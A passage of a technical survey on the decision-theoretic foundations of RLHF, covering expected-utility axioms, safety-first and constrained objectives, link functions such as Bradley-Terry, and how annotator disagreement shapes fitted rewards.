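RLHF fits scores to single responses, but the policy it then trains is a lottery over responses. Even if a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, there is a different policy for every probability between 0 and 1, so the policies are uncountable. Probabilities can also change by arbitrarily small amounts, just like accuracy in the square. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) therefore define preferences over language models, treating each model as a map from prompts to lotteries over responses. They take these preferences to be the developer's and assume that they are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy independence.

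These are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Write $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ for a lottery that uses $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise, and write $\sim$ for indifference. Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as before, now for lotteries. For all lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$, the other two axioms are:

- **Independence:** for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, $p \succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$.
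- **Continuity:** if $p \succsim q \succsim r$, there is some $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$ with $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \sim q$.

Suppose an annotator prefers the hedged answer about South Africa's president to the bare one. We toss a coin. On tails the model gives the outdated answer, and on heads it gives either the hedged or the bare answer, whichever she chose in advance. Independence requires her to choose the hedged answer, however biased the coin is.

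The annotator ranks the hedged answer first, the bare answer second and the outdated answer third. Continuity requires that, for some probability $\alpha$, a model that gives the hedged answer with probability $\alpha$ and the outdated one otherwise is exactly as good as a model that always gives the bare answer.

The small changes in this axiom are changes in probability, so it doesn't involve any distance between texts and applies to two answers however different they are.

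By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. We can construct that function from the break-even points. We assign utility 1 to the hedged answer, which is the best, and 0 to the outdated answer, which is the worst. If the annotator's break-even probability for the bare answer is 0.4, its utility is 0.4. By independence, we can replace the bare answer in any lottery with the gamble she finds equally good. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between the hedged and outdated answers, and the probability of the hedged answer is the lottery's expected utility.

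This utility function is unique up to a *positive affine transformation*, $u \mapsto cu + d$ with $c > 0$, so we can choose only its zero point and unit. The utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 from the earlier example therefore represent different rankings of lotteries. The break-even probability for the bare answer is 1/2 with the first set and 1/99 with the second. A ranking of lotteries contains this cardinal information, which a ranking of single answers lacks.

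If $U(p)$ is the expected utility of a lottery $p$, then $U(p)^3$ ranks lotteries the same way, as would any strictly increasing transformation of $U$. But in general $U(p)^3$ is not the expected value of any function on outcomes, so it cannot be the expected reward that RLHF maximises.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines when maximising a sum of rewards can express a goal for an agent that acts over many steps. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that it can do so for every goal. The paper treats a goal as a preference over lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories of observations and actions. With only the four axioms, one can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that came before. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, the paper adds a fifth axiom about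 how a step changes the strength of preferences over what follows it. The five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for such a reward and a discount factor that may vary from step to step. This result gives the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, but does not confirm or refute it.

### Safety first, then helpfulness

Suppose a developer wants a model to be safe above all, and to be helpful only as a second priority. Let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and let helpfulness $h$ range from 0 to 1. One obvious reward is

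$$r = 1000s + h.$$

This does what the developer wants for single responses, because every safe response scores at least 1000 and every unsafe one scores at most 1. A safety weight of 2 would also work.

The result is different for policies. A model that is always safe and never helpful has an expected reward of 1000. A model that fails with probability 0.0005 and has an average helpfulness of 1 gets $999.5 + 1 = 1000.5$, so training would favour it. Under this reward, a full gain in helpfulness offsets an increase of up to 0.001 in the chance of failure. Over a million requests, that is up to a thousand additional failures.

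With weight $w$, the full gain in helpfulness can offset an increase of up to $1/w$ in the chance of failure. Raising the weight lowers this limit, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. For example, a weight of a million still allows one additional failure per million requests.

A developer who accepts no risk of an unsafe answer in exchange for helpfulness violates the continuity axiom. Suppose she ranks a safe and fully helpful answer above a safe but useless one, and the useless one above an unsafe one. She prefers the useless answer to any mixture of the best and worst outcomes in which the worst has a positive probability. When that probability is zero, she prefers the mixture, so no probability makes her indifferent.

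Shakerinava and colleagues turn this into an axiom, *Safety First*, which states that any lottery with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without one. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, but assume continuity only among safe lotteries. These assumptions imply that the person compares any two lotteries by their chance of safety and, if that is equal, by their expected utility when nothing unsafe happens.

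### Alternatives to a single reward

Without continuity, the other three axioms still determine the form of the utility. They hold exactly when some vector of utilities represents the preference, with expected values compared lexicographically. Melvin Hausner published this theorem in 1954, and Shakerinava and colleagues restate it. For the safety-first developer, the vector has two components. A safe outcome gets $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets $(-1, 0)$. A policy that fails with probability 0.002 and otherwise has an average utility of 0.7 gets $(-0.002, 0.6986)$.

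Preferences determine such a vector less precisely than they determine a single utility. We can change the unit and zero point of each component, and add any multiple of the first component to the second, without changing the preferences represented. For example, $(s, h)$ and $(s, h + 5s)$ represent the same preferences, because the second component counts only when two options have the same $s$, and then $5s$ is also the same for both.

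A *constrained* objective is another option. The developer sets a maximum chance of failure and picks the most helpful policy that stays within it. The three rules can disagree even about three simple policies:

| Policy | Chance of failure | Average helpfulness | Expected value of $1000s + h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.2 | 1000.2 |
| Moderate | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 1000.4 |
| Bold | 0.009 | 1.0 | 992.0 |

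The weighted reward selects the moderate policy, the lexicographic rule selects the cautious one, and a 1% cap on the chance of failure selects the bold one.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the lexicographic rule to agents that act over many steps, with a vector of rewards for each step. In one of their examples, moving on from certain states carries a 0.1 chance of an unsafe outcome. The agent gives up a large reward from one starting point, where the other route is safer, but takes it from another, where both routes are equally safe. They prove that a finite environment with suitable discounting always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, doesn't randomise and needs no memory of the past. Ordinary single-reward problems also have such a policy, so its existence doesn't depend on continuity.

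The main practical drawback of a lexicographic rule is that the second priority may rarely affect the choice. A language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, so two policies will almost never have exactly the same chance of failure. A developer who followed the rule strictly would give up any amount of helpfulness to reduce that chance from 0.0010001 to 0.0010000. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They also offer no new training algorithm and say lexicographic optimisation is still challenging.

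Constraints avoid this problem, because within the limit only helpfulness counts. But Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of failure. Policy A never fails and has helpfulness 0.5, while policy B fails 2% of the time and has helpfulness 1. The developer must prefer A, since B exceeds the limit. Suppose the developer then mixes each policy half and half with a third one that never fails and has helpfulness 0. The mixture with B fails 1% of the time and has helpfulness 0.5, and the mixture with A never fails and has helpfulness 0.25. Both are within the limit, so the developer prefers the mixture with B, although independence requires preferring the mixture with A.

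This reversal affects training, because the best policy in a constrained problem with many steps may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. The limit also creates a discontinuity, since a policy with a 1.01% chance of failure is unacceptable however helpful it is, while one with a 0.99% chance is acceptable.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) gives an example in which any chance of an unacceptable event makes everything else irrelevant. Among policies with no such risk, the person maximises expected utility. Among the rest, only the size of the risk matters, so helpfulness doesn't break ties. This preference fails continuity. It also fails one direction of independence, because even if the hedged answer is better than the bare one, mixing each with the same small risk makes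 them equally good. No reward function can express such a preference, but the paper shows that optimal policies can exist where no reward function does. For language models this rule would be stricter than the lexicographic one, since if every policy a model could follow carried some risk, its helpfulness would not affect the ranking of those policies.

### Is continuity a technicality?

There is a good case for requiring continuity. People routinely accept tiny risks of disaster for small benefits, as when they cross a road to buy bread. Anyone who says that no benefit could justify a one-in-a-billion chance of failure must explain why they accept such chances elsewhere. A large finite weight may also reproduce lexicographic choices exactly. If a computer stored probabilities only in steps of one millionth, any weight above a million on safety would rule out all the trades that the safety-first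 developer rejects. Finitely many choices can't distinguish an infinite weight from a sufficiently large one.

The same reasoning works for many fixed environments. Suppose any two non-random policies available to an agent are either equally likely to be safe or differ in that probability by at least 0.01. If helpfulness is between 0 and 1, any weight above 100 on safety selects the same policy as the lexicographic rule. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that simpler single rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But a weight that is large enough in one environment may be too small in another, and a developer who writes a reward function before deployment does not know which trades the model will be able to make.

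The opposing view is that continuity is a claim about values. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that whoever writes down a reward function forces the goal to obey the axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Their examples concern other axioms. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, which conflicts with completeness, and some attitudes to risk conflict with independence. But the argument applies equally to continuity, which implies that any harm is worth risking for a given benefit if its probability is small enough. Many people would reject this for some harms, at least when asked directly.

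Continuity can also imply more than it appears to. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* argues that completeness and transitivity are hidden in Debreu's theorem. Suppose an annotator prefers one answer to another only if it is at least as good in both accuracy and brevity, and better in one. She prefers (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), but if the first answer loses any brevity, she can no longer compare the two. The paper calls such a preference *fragile*, and shows that a well-known theory of incomplete preferences over lotteries implies fragility. So on a connected set, requiring strict preferences to survive small changes may unintentionally rule out incomparable options.

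Psychologists have studied whether people really refuse trade-offs. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which a slightly higher chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some participants ignored small differences in the chance of winning and chose the larger prize, but chose the better chance when the difference was large. This rule is *non-compensatory*, because each choice depends on one attribute and the other cannot make up for it. Following this rule also made their preferences cyclic, since they preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

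A safety-first rule that ignores small differences has the same defect. Suppose a developer ignores differences of up to 0.001 in the chance of failure. Three policies fail with probabilities 0, 0.0008 and 0.0016, and each is more helpful than the one before. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third. The choices of Tversky's participants are therefore poor evidence for Hausner's vectors, which always represent transitive preferences. Those choices show that some people compare options one attribute at a time, and that ignoring small differences when doing so can violate transitivity, an axiom that almost everyone wants to keep.

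Research on *protected values* bears more directly on continuity. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term in 1997 for values that people say they would not trade for any amount of anything else, such as the survival of a species. Taken literally, these refusals to trade describe lexicographic preferences. But Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people relaxed their refusals when the chance or the amount of harm was small enough. This suggests that many of them gave the value a very large weight rather than an infinite one.

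Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing the goals people express from how they behave in pursuing them. This is a fair defence of the axioms as standards for a goal, but it is less helpful for RLHF, which infers the goal from people's behaviour.

Continuity is a technicality for scores of single responses and a substantive but often reasonable assumption for policies. Those who accept it still have to choose the weight. Raising the weight from a thousand to a million changes the failure rate that a given gain in helpfulness can justify by a factor of a thousand. Both weights rank single responses identically, so an annotator who only ranks responses gives no information about which weight to use.

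## What do noisy pairwise choices identify beyond a ranking?

How often people choose one response over another can reveal more than which response they rank higher. If 99% of annotators choose the hedged answer over the outdated one, but only 55% choose it over the bare one, the reward gap is presumably larger in the first case. To put numbers on the gaps, we need an assumption about how the size of a gap affects how often people choose each response.

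### A known link determines reward differences

Suppose we know exactly how often annotators choose $y_1$ over $y_2$, for every pair of responses to a prompt $x$. Suppose also that the probabilities follow

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

for a strictly increasing link $F$ that we know. We can then undo the link:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = F^{-1}\big(P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

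Under Bradley-Terry, $F^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the choice.

If two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ produce the same choice probabilities, they must have the same reward differences between responses to each prompt. So $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the same for every response $y$ to the prompt $x$. Conversely, adding $c(x)$ to every reward for a prompt leaves the differences, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. Choice probabilities with a known link thus determine the reward up to one additive constant per prompt.

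This is far more than a ranking provides. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 rank our three answers identically, but annotators would choose hedged over bare 73% of the time under the first set and practically always under the second.

The link function also sets the unit of reward. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) write the Bradley-Terry model with a constant $\gamma$ that multiplies the reward gap and stands for the evaluator's expertise. Doubling $\gamma$ and halving every reward leaves all probabilities unchanged, so if $\gamma$ is unknown, we can identify the rewards only up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant.

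Information about the size of reward differences comes from inconsistent choices by one annotator or disagreement between several. A gap in log-odds therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over another, which may not be how much the choice matters to them.

### Compared responses must form a connected graph

Suppose annotators choose the hedged answer over the bare one 73% of the time, and the bare answer over the outdated one 62% of the time. Bradley-Terry turns these figures into reward gaps of $\log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99$ and $\log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$. If we give the outdated answer a reward of 0, the bare answer gets 0.49 and the hedged answer gets 1.48. The model predicts that annotators would choose hedged over outdated 81.5% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two answers.

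We could fill in the missing pair because a chain of comparisons connects its two responses. In a *comparison graph*, each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that annotators compared. If we add a fourth reply that declines to discuss politics, and annotators compare only the hedged answer with the bare one and the outdated answer with the refusal, the graph has two separate pieces. We can then add 10 to the rewards of both the hedged and the bare answer without changing the probability of any choice the annotators were asked to make. Each piece has its own free constant, and a single well-measured comparison between the pieces would remove one of them. Responses to different prompts always lie in different pieces, so there is at least one constant per prompt.

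Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so their graphs consist of many separate lines. A reward model still scores responses outside the graph, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Liu and colleagues explain this for a linear reward $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $\eta$ a list of weights. Choices determine $\eta$ only in the directions in which the features of compared responses differ. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity. If one pair of responses differs only in accuracy, and a pair for another prompt differs only in brevity, the two reward gaps determine both weights, and therefore the reward difference between any two responses. If all compared responses are equally brief, the weight on brevity stays undetermined however many labels we collect. Linearity lets us infer reward differences between responses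 that no comparisons connect, but these may be wrong if the true reward is not linear.

### Perfectly consistent choices send the rewards to infinity

If annotators always choose hedged over bare, bare over outdated, and hedged over outdated, every probability is 1. No finite gap between rewards gives a logistic probability of 1, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the gaps. A gap of 5 gives an average loss of 0.0067, and a gap of 10 gives 0.000045. Multiplying the rewards by ever larger numbers brings the loss towards zero whether they start at 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1, or at any other values in the right order. Noiseless choices therefore identify the order of the rewards but not the ratio between the gaps.

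The same problem arises whenever we can split the responses into two groups so that every choice between them favours the same group. The loss then keeps falling as we raise all the scores in the favoured group together. Statisticians call such data *separable*. If each response has its own free score, a finite best fit exists and is unique up to an added constant exactly when the comparison graph is connected and no such split is possible.

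A prompt with two responses and one label is always separable. Early stopping and the network's shared parameters can keep the scores finite, but they then also influence the size of the gaps between them. *ResponseRank* therefore states that standard RLHF relies entirely on generalisation between comparisons to learn preference strength.

Another remedy is to penalise large rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a \hat u(a)^2$ to the average loss, where $\hat u(a)$ is the fitted score of response $a$, and prove that the minimum is then unique. With our three perfectly ranked answers, the minimum puts the bare answer exactly halfway between the other two for every $\lambda > 0$, because reversing the order and the signs of the three scores leaves the penalised loss unchanged. Each gap is about 2.6 for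 $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 4.3 for $\lambda = 0.001$. Both the equal spacing and the size of the gaps come from the penalty, and the annotators may in fact think the bare answer nearly as good as the hedged one, or nearly as bad as the outdated one.

### How much depends on the choice of link?

The *normal link* is the main alternative to the logistic link. It assumes that people judge each response with a normally distributed error, and it uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ as $F$. In the example with 73% and 62%, it gives gaps of 0.613 and 0.305. Their sum is 0.918, and $\Phi(0.918)$ is about 82.1%, compared with 81.5% for the logistic link.

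Only a very large experiment could separate these two predictions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two proportions near $p$, at the usual 5% significance level, we need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.149}{0.0056^2} \approx 38{,}000$$

labels for hedged against outdated. This assumes that we already know the other two probabilities exactly. If we have to estimate all three from equally many labels, we need about 90,000 per pair. By comparison, the whole MultiPref dataset contains about 42,000 labels.

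The choice of link can matter. Suppose annotators choose the hedged answer over the bare one 90% of the time, and the bare answer over the outdated one 90% of the time. The logistic link predicts that the hedged answer beats the outdated one 98.8% of the time, and the normal link predicts 99.5%. The predicted share of people who choose the outdated answer therefore differs by more than a factor of two, which about 1,500 labels would reveal. The links also imply different relative sizes for reward gaps. The gap behind a 99% win is 4.6 times the gap behind a 73% win under the logistic link, and 3.8 times under the normal link. When most comparisons are close, two links can fit almost equally well and still assign noticeably different rewards to the few clear winners.

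### Debreu's result for an unknown link

Suppose we know only that the link $F$ is strictly increasing and treats both responses symmetrically, so that $F(-t) = 1 - F(t)$. Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$. Then $p(a,b) \ge p(c,d)$ exactly when $r(a) - r(b) \ge r(c) - r(d)$, so these probabilities determine the order of the reward *differences* as well as the order of the rewards.

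In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Gérard Debreu asked when probabilities have a scale of this kind. His *quadruple condition* requires that if $p(a,b) \ge p(c,d)$, then $p(a,c) \ge p(b,d)$. If a scale exists, the condition must hold, because $u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d)$ rearranges to $u(a) - u(c) \ge u(b) - u(d)$.

His other condition, *solvability*, is a form of continuity. For any number $q$ between $p(b,a)$ and $p(c,a)$, there must be an option $d$ with $p(d,a) = q$.

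Under these two conditions, there is a function $u$ whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities. It is unique except for its zero point and unit, even though we never specified the link.

For example, suppose the options are accuracy levels from 0 to 1 and the probabilities change continuously with accuracy. We set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$, and look for a level $m$ with $p(1,m) = p(m,0)$. As $m$ rises from 0 to 1, $p(m,0)$ rises from one half to $p(1,0)$, while $p(1,m)$ falls from $p(1,0)$ to one half, so they must be equal somewhere in between. Equal probabilities mean equal utility gaps under any strictly increasing link, so $u(m) = 1/2$. The same search within each half gives the levels with utility 1/4 and 3/4, and repeated halving gives the rest of the scale. If $m$ is 0.7, the function $u(x) = x$ is wrong, even though it is continuous and ranks accuracy levels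 correctly. Once we have the scale, we can also recover the link, because the choice probability for any pair with utility gap $t$ is $F(t)$.

Continuity contributes much more here than it did for rankings, where it placed no constraint on the relative sizes of utility differences. It contributes through solvability, which guarantees that intermediate options exist, and the choice probabilities determine how to space those options in utility.

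With finitely many options, the intermediate ones may be missing. Take our three answers again, with probabilities of 73%, 62% and 81.5%. If the link is unknown, we learn only that the gap between hedged and bare is larger than the gap between bare and outdated. If we set the outdated answer's reward to 0 and the hedged one's to 1, the bare answer's reward can be anything strictly between 0 and 0.5, because for each such value some increasing link fits all three probabilities exactly. A policy that gives the hedged answer a quarter of the time and the outdated answer otherwise has an expected reward of 0.25. That is better than always giving the bare answer if the bare answer's reward is 0.1, and worse if it is 0.49. Even unlimited labels on these three pairs would not tell us which policy is better.

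More responses add more inequalities and usually narrow the range. But on a finite set, the quadruple condition doesn't guarantee that a scale exists. That requires further conditions on longer combinations of pairs. The set of all texts can't satisfy solvability either, except in the trivial case where annotators are equally likely to choose either text in every pair, because there are only countably many texts and solvability requires one for each of uncountably many probabilities. For uniqueness alone, it would be enough for the rewards of available texts to come arbitrarily close to every level in their range. This is a plausible idealisation for long answers, but we would have to measure tiny differences between probabilities to use it.

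### Methods that rely less on the link

*ResponseRank* infers the order of reward differences from response times, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. It sorts comparisons by speed only within groups where speeds are comparable, such as those from a single annotator, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps. In experiments with simulated response times, it matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. The method still makes a parametric assumption, because its loss uses an exponential formula for the probability of each ordering. With one comparison per group, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. A ranking of the gaps among three answers also leaves the middle reward undetermined within a range, as choice frequencies do when the link is unknown.

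Zhang and Ying skip the reward model and train the policy directly. Their algorithm changes the policy's parameters by a small random amount and samples batches of behaviour from the old and the changed policy. Evaluators say which batch is better, and the algorithm takes a majority vote over many pairs of batches. It moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the changed policy wins and in the opposite direction if it loses. This requires only the sign of the difference between the two policies' expected rewards. The proof assumes that the link is smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero, and that evaluators respond to the average reward of each batch.

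Batches are necessary because a policy can win most single comparisons and still have a lower expected reward. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 1.1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. If evaluators nearly always notice which response is better, the second policy wins 90% of single comparisons. With batches of 100 responses, it wins only about 45%. So even the majority choice between batches provides cardinal information, much as choices between lotteries do. A person who prefers two bare answers to one hedged and one outdated answer shows that a bare answer is worth more than the average of the other two. But Zhang and Ying concede that people may not judge the average of a large batch accurately. They also guarantee only that their method reaches a policy that small parameter changes no longer improve, up to an error that depends on the batch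 size.

### When annotators disagree, the fit averages win rates

All the results so far assume that one reward function generates everyone's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people choose a response over a random alternative.

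Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer samples responses for comparison, and let each response have its own score. At a finite minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero, which means

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,P(y \succ z).$$

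The right side is the Borda count of $y$. The left side is the same strictly increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The fitted reward can conflict with majority opinion. Suppose three annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as hedged, bare, outdated, and two rank them as bare, outdated, hedged. The hedged answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. The bare answer wins 40% of the votes against hedged and 100% against outdated, so its average is 70%. If all pairs are equally common, the bare answer therefore gets the highest fitted reward.

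The result also depends on how often each answer is sampled. If the hedged and bare answers are equally common, the bare answer ranks first when the outdated answer makes up more than 20% of the samples, and the hedged answer ranks first when that share is below 20%. This happens even if preferences stay the same and we know every choice probability exactly. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, sampling frequencies would not affect the fit, because the correct reward gaps would match the choice probabilities for every pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the sample may influence the reward.

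### Pooled choices may not reveal average utility

Many developers would like the reward to represent the average utility of a response across people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how badly a pooled fit can miss it. Suppose 70% of people prefer a new response to a default one by 1 unit, and 30% dislike it by 10 units. Each person chooses according to Bradley-Terry with their own utilities. The pooled probability of choosing the new response is

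$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.512,$$

so the fitted gap is about +0.05, while the average utility gap is $0.7 - 3 = -2.3$. Making the minority's dislike a hundred times stronger would hardly affect the fit, because those people already choose the default almost every time.

The same paper derives a general formula for linear utilities and normally distributed feature differences. The fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights, in which people whose choices vary more count for more. People with strong preferences choose predictably, so they count for little.

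A better estimator can't solve this in general. One label per person would look the same if everyone had a gap of +0.05. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover even the order of average utilities from unlimited comparisons with hidden context. In their setting, each person chooses without error. For example, if 70% of people choose response A over response B, they may prefer A slightly while the other 30% prefer B strongly, or they may prefer A strongly while the others prefer B slightly. Average utility is higher for B in the first case and for A in the second, but the comparisons are identical.

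Some assumptions about how people disagree make it possible to recover the order of average utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order is correct if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Aouad and colleagues instead assume symmetry, meaning that people's deviations from the average utility gap are equally likely in either direction. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so their *sign estimator* looks for the reward that agrees with the most recorded choices and ignores the predicted probabilities. In simulations with artificial personas calibrated to real users, it disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, against 12% for the standard fit. The two-group example violates the symmetry assumption, and the sign estimator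 would also side with the 70% there.

### Different populations can produce the same comparisons

Developers might also want to know which kinds of annotators they have. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that binary comparisons cannot identify hidden annotator types, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. Two imaginary populations illustrate the first claim. In one, half the people rank the hedged answer first, the bare answer second and the outdated answer last, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. In the other, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, even though a third of the second population ranks the bare answer first and nobody in the first population does.

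A full ranking from each person would distinguish the two populations. So would several comparisons from the same person, if the dataset recorded who made them, because anyone in the first population who compares the bare answer with both of the others chooses it exactly once. The types are unidentifiable because the dataset contains only pairwise comparisons and doesn't record which annotator made each one.

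Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion was used. They tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, each paired with one safe and one harmful response. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

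Their alternative gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. In one version the distribution is normal, and the model estimates its mean and variance. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, as one would expect if mixing the criteria caused extra disagreement. In another version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values, penalising responses with a wide spread of utilities reduced the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%.

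These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the model's estimates depend on assuming that the utilities of two responses vary independently and that their distributions have a particular form. The model is useful for flagging responses that annotators disagree about, but it does not recover what each group wants.

### Cycles and majority labels

Disagreement can also produce choices that no reward function fits, as with the three groups of annotators whose pooled choices formed a cycle. Changing the link function doesn't help. Under any increasing link, an option chosen over another more than half the time must have the higher reward, but the reward gaps around a cycle sum to zero, so they can't all be positive.

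*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among thousands of responses may affect few comparisons, and Xiao and colleagues offer a reason RLHF works fairly well anyway. They argue that when each pair has at most one label, the fitted reward puts first, if there is one, the *Condorcet winner*, which is the response that beats every other response in a majority of comparisons. With several labels per pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward then ranks responses by how many contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

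In the example with five annotators, this would put the hedged answer first. But the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, and if 60% of people prefer one response, a single label has a 40% chance of favoring the other. Majority labels also remove the frequencies that determine reward gaps. A response that wins every comparison after the vote makes the data separable, so its fitted reward grows without bound unless something else limits it.

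Another option is to drop the scalar reward and optimise a policy directly against pairwise preferences, as in *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Halpern and colleagues discuss. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three-answer cycle, that policy gives each answer with probability one third.

### Richer representations expose more disagreement

Whether a reward model encounters a cycle depends on which responses it represents differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies rewards of the form $r(x,y) = g(\phi(x,y))$, where the *representation* $\phi$ is a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt $x$ and response $y$. Responses with the same representation must receive the same reward.

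In their example, people prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. The responses have features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), respectively. A representation that keeps only the first feature merges the first and third responses, so it must predict an even split between them, although people choose the third two-thirds of the time. A representation with both features separates all three responses, but no scalar reward can fit the cycle.

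They turn this into an exact formula for the *excess loss*, the amount by which a reward's loss exceeds that of a model that knows every pooled probability. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled probability for a pair, and $\tilde p_\phi$ its average over all pairs that look the same to the representation. With $\Delta r$ for the reward gap,

$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r)\big).$$

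The first term, the *embedding loss*, is the information lost by merging responses. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how badly a scalar reward fits the preferences still visible after merging.

In the example with one feature, $\tilde p_\phi$ is one half for every pair, so equal rewards fit it perfectly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. With both features, the embedding loss is zero, but the best rewards are still equal, so the agreement cost is 0.057. Adding the second feature moves the loss from the embedding term to the agreement term and leaves the total unchanged.

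Dong and colleagues go further and argue that both the smallest and the largest representation can be suboptimal. They tested this on synthetic annotators with cyclic disagreements and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

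The shift between the two terms is convincing, but cycles alone cannot explain a rise in the total. If a richer representation preserves every distinction that a poorer one makes, as in the synthetic experiments, every reward function available before is still available, so the lowest achievable excess loss cannot increase. Their theorem gives only a lower bound on the loss, and only for rewards whose gaps stay within limits that change with the representation. A rise in the measured total must come from rewards that fall short of the best fit. In their tests of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy without a separate reward model, they kept the policy fixed rather than refitting it for each dimension. With limited data, a large representation can also overfit, but that would be ordinary estimation error.

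Continuity limits how much a model loses by merging similar responses. Suppose each annotator's utility has a Lipschitz bound $L$, and the representation merges only responses within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Merging then shifts the utility of each response in a pair by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the difference between their utilities shifts by at most $2L\varepsilon$. Because the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, the choice probability changes by at most $L\varepsilon/2$. Dong and colleagues prove a slightly more general version of this bound. If $L = 0.05$ per word and the representation merges answers up to two words apart, each choice probability is off by at most 5 percentage points. But such a small $L$ is implausible for word distance, as the example of the bare and outdated answers showed.

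## What do comparisons of whole trajectories reveal about step rewards?

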